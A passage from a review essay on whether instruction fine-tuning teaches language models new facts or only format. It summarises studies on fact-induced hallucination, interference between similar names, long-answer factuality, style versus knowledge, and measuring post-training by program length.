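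Training on new facts can also damage the format of a model's answers, and a test may then record a loss of ability. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-tuned models on short answers about new facts. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on tests of instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and code, all of which require written answers. They fell by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that the team scored from the probabilities of the options. The models had started to give very short answers, and the typical response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. The team prevented most of the loss by training the models at the same time to match their own earlier answers to general instructions, and the models still learned as many new facts.

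A change of format cannot explain the drop in accuracy that Kaplan and colleagues measured, because models trained only on known facts learned the same short format and kept their accuracy.

Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a real instruction dataset. Its accuracy on facts that the base model reliably produced rose from 82.1% to 86.9%, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth pass. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. Both methods also kept most or all of the improvement in following instructions. The pattern matches the controlled experiment, but the evidence is weaker because the test had only 229 questions and ordinary fine-tuning ended 2.6 points below the base model, a difference of about six questions.

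### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that training on Unknown facts rewards the model for giving answers it has no basis for, and that it learns to do the same on other questions. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this explanation for questions a model cannot answer, where its wrong answers tended to resemble the responses to unfamiliar examples in its training data. Another possible explanation is that new facts displace old ones as the model's storage fills up.

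Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations against a third, interference between similar names. They trained the smallest Qwen model on invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the facts in both cases, but after a million facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points with the name-like places and by no more than 4 with the random identifiers. Full storage should have caused similar damage in both cases. So should a general habit of guessing, although the model may have learned to guess only about names that look like real places.

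Interference works as follows. A model represents each name as a vector, a long list of numbers, and similar names tend to have similar vectors. The same weights turn all these vectors into answers. When training adjusts the weights so that Bergadena leads to Greece, it also moves the answer for Milan slightly towards Greece. One such change rarely matters, but after thousands of them a wrong country can overtake Italy. In the team's simplified model of this process,

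$$\text{change in Milan's score for Greece} = \eta \times c \times (k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $c$ does not depend on Milan, and the last term measures how similar the vectors for the two names are.

To check whether more similarity means more damage, the team made two intermediate sets of names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with random tokens. Before training, they measured how similar each set was to real cities, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way. They then trained on 10,000 facts of each kind.

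| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The order fits the explanation, but the damage grows much faster than the similarity. Kaplan and colleagues present the equation as a way to predict which facts will be damaged most, but not how large the damage will be.

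Other experiments suggest that learning new facts changes how a model processes the question. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented people, controlling each person's birth year, death year, degree subject and university. Learning new facts reduced the weight that the models' attention layers gave to the person's name when producing an answer. The larger the reduction, the more errors the models made. *PRISM* (2026) summarises a related finding, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can suppress the cues specific to a subject, so that the model gives a generic but plausible answer.

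Dang and colleagues also found that errors spread mainly through shared wording. When they trained a model on unknown facts in one reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.6 points on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning but different wording. Even a few unknown facts greatly reduced accuracy if the training data contained no known facts of the same type, such as which universities other people attended. Putting known facts at the end of training recovered much of the loss. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

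Reduced attention and interference may be parts of the same process. Kaplan and colleagues saw the full loss when they trained only the feed-forward layers, so it can occur without any change to the attention layers' weights. Attention can still shift, because each attention layer works on the output of earlier layers. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) also locates the damage in the feed-forward layers. In small models trained on invented biographies, fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the facts stored in those layers.

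### Long answers

Instruction datasets mostly contain longer responses, which can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested whether removing the unknown facts makes long answers more accurate. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-4B on 3,468 human-written responses, either unchanged or modified in one of several ways.

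Their main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each response into separate claims. A second model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and at most two get an answer that contradicts it. The second model then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

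The team asked the tuned models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Training responses | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own responses (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own responses, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Claims with low probability removed (UNIT) | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
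| Claims the base model could not recall removed (Recall Rewrite) | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite cut the number of unsupported claims from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the model refused half the requests and gave half as many supported claims. The share in the last column leaves out refusals, so part of the improvement comes from not writing about the people the model knew least about. UNIT removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability. It cut unsupported claims by about a third, while refusals stayed rare and the number of supported claims hardly changed, so it is better evidence that matching the training data to the model's knowledge helps.

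Training on the base model's own responses did not help, probably because those responses contain false claims too. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training for reasoning made models more likely to repeat false answers they had generated during that training.

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of known claims in the training data directly, keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers and refusals the same. The share of claims in the model's biographies that were supported was 51.8% when all the factual claims in training were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were. Gekhman and colleagues' equation would suggest a steadier decline. Instead, almost all the improvement came between half known and all known, and refusals rose over the same interval from 13 to 214 of the 500 requests.

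## Whether it follows that fine-tuning adds only format

The common view follows from the two findings only if slow learning of new facts means that tuning adds hardly any, and if everything else it adds is format. Defenders can accept that researchers have deliberately taught models facts, because their claim is about ordinary assistant training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025) supports them. Base models prompted with worked examples and rough hints about content gave responses as similar to tuned models' responses as those were to each other. However, the hints may have supplied some of the content, and similarity between responses is an imprecise test of whether a model knows a particular fact.

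### Teaching tone and teaching facts

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) begins with two experiments that seem to confirm a claim developers often hear, that fine-tuning works for style and fails for knowledge. Both experiments used LoRA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

For style, they rewrote short chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate model on 500 to 700 chats in each tone. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy, where guessing would average 10%. For knowledge, they trained models on 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after Gemini's training data ends. They asked the models questions such as what heat index the Philippine town of Iba recorded on 28 April 2024. The models answered 11% correctly.

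However, these experiments differ in several ways at once. The team estimates that a tone takes about five bits of information to specify, but the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The team also trained and tested the tone models on chats, but trained the fact models on articles and tested them with questions.

To separate these factors, Zhao and colleagues ran nearly 4,000 experiments on Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller 1.5 Flash. They invented facts about real and fictional people, companies and species, and about characters for the model to play. They presented the facts as question-and-answer pairs, conversations, articles or worked reasoning problems, always with about 10,000 characters of text per fact. They kept only test questions that a model answered correctly five times out of five with the facts in its prompt.

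The form of the training text mattered a great deal. Question-and-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best results on every kind of test except reasoning problems. Models trained on these pairs were better at filling in blanks in Wikipedia-style articles than models trained on articles. Training on articles gave fairly low accuracy on all the tests, especially on direct questions.

Numbers were harder for models to learn than categories, such as which other fossils are found near a given one. Wrong numbers were nearly always of the right order of magnitude. For example, one model gave 912 donors for a campaign that had 578. Models also struggled to use a new fact in multi-step reasoning, even when they could state it if asked and had trained on similar problems. Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the team increased the data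 and training in proportion.

It made little difference whether the facts concerned a real entity or a character for the model to play. If fine-tuning were suited to changing a model's manner but not to teaching it about the world, the facts about the character should have been easier to learn.

The 11% is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning can't teach facts, since that experiment combined articles, numbers and a lot of information. But a developer with thousands of facts to teach still faces the fall in accuracy. The size of the fall probably depends on the set-up, because Kaplan and colleagues taught about 95% of 8,000 new facts in their LoRA runs.

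### From British English to the World Cup

Zhao and colleagues also argue that teaching a style and teaching a fact lie on one continuum. In their example, writing in British English is writing as if you were British. A small step further is acting like an athlete who plays for England at the World Cup, and another is acting as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. They say this last step is the same as having learned that England won.

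Five bits are enough to specify one of 32 styles or the winner among 32 teams, so a single fact need not take up more room in a model's weights than a tone does.

But small steps can connect two different things. At one end of the chain, training selects a behaviour the model already has, while at the other it supplies missing information. A base model can already write British English if the prompt calls for it, because its pre-training text contains plenty. No prompt will reliably get it to name the winner of a tournament played after its training data ends, unless the prompt gives the answer away.

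Zhao and colleagues' own evidence also casts doubt on the last step. A model might name England when asked who won, but ignore the victory in a problem that depends on it. Such a model acts as if England won only when asked directly, which is less than most people mean by knowing it.

So the argument is effective against the idea that fine-tuning can change only style and can't add facts. But there is still a distinction between bringing out knowledge a model already has and adding new knowledge, and the common view depends only on that distinction.

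### Whether a model can use the facts it learns

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested whether a model can use new facts or only repeat them. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the training data for the base model Llama-3-8B ends. For example, Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question was which artist had the most streamed song, and the two-step question was who that artist's father was.

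The team fully fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with answers that also described the event. They did the same with a version they had first trained on 2,700 examples to answer other questions step by step. None of those examples contained news from after the cutoff. The table gives accuracy before and after training on the events.

| Model | Direct questions | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
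| Base model | 8% → 65% | 12% → 37% |
| Base model with reasoning training first | 32% → 81% | 27% → 55% |

A model could answer the direct questions by memorising them, since they were in the training data. The two-step questions were not in that data, and to answer the one about Cyrus a model has to combine the new fact with something it learned in pre-training. The rise from 27% to 55% comes from only 100 questions, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that fine-tuning *cannot* add knowledge. Putting the event in the prompt worked better still, at 71%. Training on the text of the events without questions reached only 39%, which is consistent with what Zhao and colleagues found about the weakness of article-style data.

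In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) study why some new facts spread to related questions and others don't. They took relations that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, with crab for Europe and zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned models on statements about individual places, such as that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows a crab, but never told the models that the emblem depends on the continent. Finally, they tested whether a model would also give the crab to a place missing from the training data, such as Munich.

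The experiment covered 70 relations and eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. All the models memorised every fact they trained on, but their performance on the missing cases varied widely between relations. The best predictor of that performance was how easily a linear classifier could read the original answer (here, the continent) from the model's internal representation of the place before fine-tuning. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. How well the model could state the original fact was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74, and part of that correlation came from its overlap with linear readability.

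Both sides can use this result. The claim that Munich's emblem is a crab appears in no pre-training text, so fine-tuning did add something. But the model extended what it learned beyond the training examples only where pre-training had already organised the places in a convenient way. The invented facts all follow a hidden rule, so the experiment is weaker evidence about facts such as birth dates, which follow no such rule.

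### Whether everything else is format

Gekhman and colleagues' MaybeKnown result already counts against the idea that whatever isn't a new fact must be format. Raghavendra and colleagues' main experiments concern skills. They fully fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions, and found that accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ as a power law:

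$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, $a$ is 19.47 and $b$ is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% accuracy for 100 examples, 48% for 1,000 and 62% for the full 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. For coding, the same model gains only about 10% from ten times the data. The mathematics curve has to flatten before about 280,000 examples, where the formula would pass 100%.

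If fine-tuning taught only format, a model should stop improving once it had learned the format. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Format errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

They also trained one model on 1,000 examples from LIMA and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model got 14.7% of the GSM8K problems right, and the mathematics-trained model got 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, using Zhou and colleagues' judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's responses to these problems in 84.4% of pairwise comparisons. Much of the original evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis came from preference comparisons, which in this case favored presentation over correct answers.

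Defenders' best reply is that better access to abilities the model already has would produce the same curve. Perhaps the base model can already solve many of these problems, but unreliably, and each additional batch of examples makes it a little more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". A rise in accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations. To do that, researchers could sample the base model many times on each problem, as Gekhman and colleagues did with facts, and check whether the tuned model solves any that the base model never does.

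Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide strong evidence that much of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from access to skills the base model already has. On the same mathematics test, the base models they studied scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The largest, Olmo3-32B, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, most of which is the code that runs the model. The remainder, probably about 80 bytes, is too small to teach school mathematics, so the base model must already have had the skill.

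The skill gains may also come from a different stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal supervised training on form alone taught a model the form, and that the model's reasoning improved during the reinforcement learning that followed. The model had only a billion weights, and the paper leaves larger models to future work.

If the reply about access is correct, tuning may add no knowledge, but it does add more than format. A model that solves 62% of the problems, after solving far fewer before tuning, has changed its answers as well as how it presents them.

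### Shallow and deep changes

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the improvement is superficial. A language model's final layer turns the earlier layers' output into a score for each possible next token. The team trained only this layer of a base model to imitate the tuned version's token probabilities. They called any resulting gain superficial because the earlier layers still processed the text exactly as before.

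Llama-2 base models with a new output layer gave no toxic or harmful responses on the tests, and neither did Meta's chat versions. The new layer recovered only part of the chat versions' gain over the base models on mathematics (GSM8K) and on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are true and informative.

| Model | Share of mathematics gain | Share of TruthfulQA gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53% | 94% |
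| Llama-2-13B | 62% | 67% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 74% |
| Qwen-3B | 38% | 74% |

Chen and colleagues' headline figures, 58% for mathematics and 78% for TruthfulQA, cover only the two Llama models. The mathematics share is much lower for the other two models. The Llama figures also include the effect of human feedback, as in Lin and colleagues' comparison.

One of their examples shows that a new output layer can get the base model to work step by step without getting the sum right. A shopper buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it calculated the cost of each purchase correctly, as $204, $160 and $330, but wrongly added them up to $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694.

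The new layer changed the layout of the answer, and that layout led the model to multiply where it had not before. A change of format can therefore help a model use a skill it already has, which makes it harder to tell whether a given improvement comes from a change in format or in skill.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial. They also found that the method gives low accuracy for the amount of information it adds. Nor does a change to early layers necessarily add anything new, since it may only alter how a model uses what it already has. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a case where post-training (all the training after pre-training) seems to have left a model's representation of a text largely intact. It changed weights in the early layers that affected how the model drew on that representation when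 processing the question, and the model's judgements got worse. The remaining 42% in Chen and colleagues' mathematics results could likewise reflect access to existing knowledge, new skill or some of each.

### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the question of where a change takes place by asking how much information it takes. They define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

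$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The program's length includes everything someone adds to the model: the code, any prompt, any compressed training examples and any adapter weights. It excludes the model and standard software libraries. Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many tasks would need a very long program without the model but need only a short one with it.

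No procedure can compute this minimum, so the team searched among prompts, small training sets and LoRA adapters for short programs that work. Every length they report is therefore an upper bound. A program of 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on the mathematics test, and much longer programs barely improved on that.

The definition also gives them an answer to Raghavendra and colleagues. A model can be easy to adapt to a score of 70% and hard to adapt to 90%, so it is unsurprising that accuracy keeps rising with more data. But the team declines to say how short a program or how high a score would count as superficial. That is honest, since any threshold would be arbitrary, but without one the hypothesis becomes a matter of degree, and it is hard to say what result would refute it.

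They then compared models before and after post-training. For the pre-trained Olmo3-7B, the best score they could find required a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) for mathematics and 25 million bits (3 megabytes) for instruction following. For the pre-trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the mathematics score levelled off only at about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the scores. The scores were also higher, with SmolLM3's best mathematics result rising from 58.4% to 82.8%.

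The gigabyte figure is probably far too high. It is about the size of SmolLM3, so the program presumably contained a complete retrained copy of the model. The team estimates the mathematics training set at about 30 million bits, and a program could in principle store the data and repeat the training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret the drop as post-training bringing out abilities the model already had. The measurements are also consistent with post-training adding the missing information to the weights, so that the program no longer has to supply it. The post-training data for both models included training examples for both tests, which the team acknowledges could explain part of the effect.

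A short program also doesn't mean that a model learned no facts. Suppose a fact takes 50 bits, roughly twice the information in a random eight-digit number. Then 151 kilobytes could hold about 24,000 facts, almost four times as many as Gekhman and colleagues used in each training run. The programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found probably hold very few facts, because mathematics, translation and instruction following don't call for obscure ones, but the size of the programs doesn't establish this.

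Within this framework, the cases can be told apart by comparing the length of the shortest program that uses the model with the length of the shortest one that doesn't. For a list of 24,000 random telephone numbers, the model would barely shorten the program, which must contain the numbers either way. For school mathematics, it should make the program far shorter. In practice, though, the length of the shortest program without a model is so hard to estimate that Vergara-Browne and colleagues leave it out of their version of the hypothesis.
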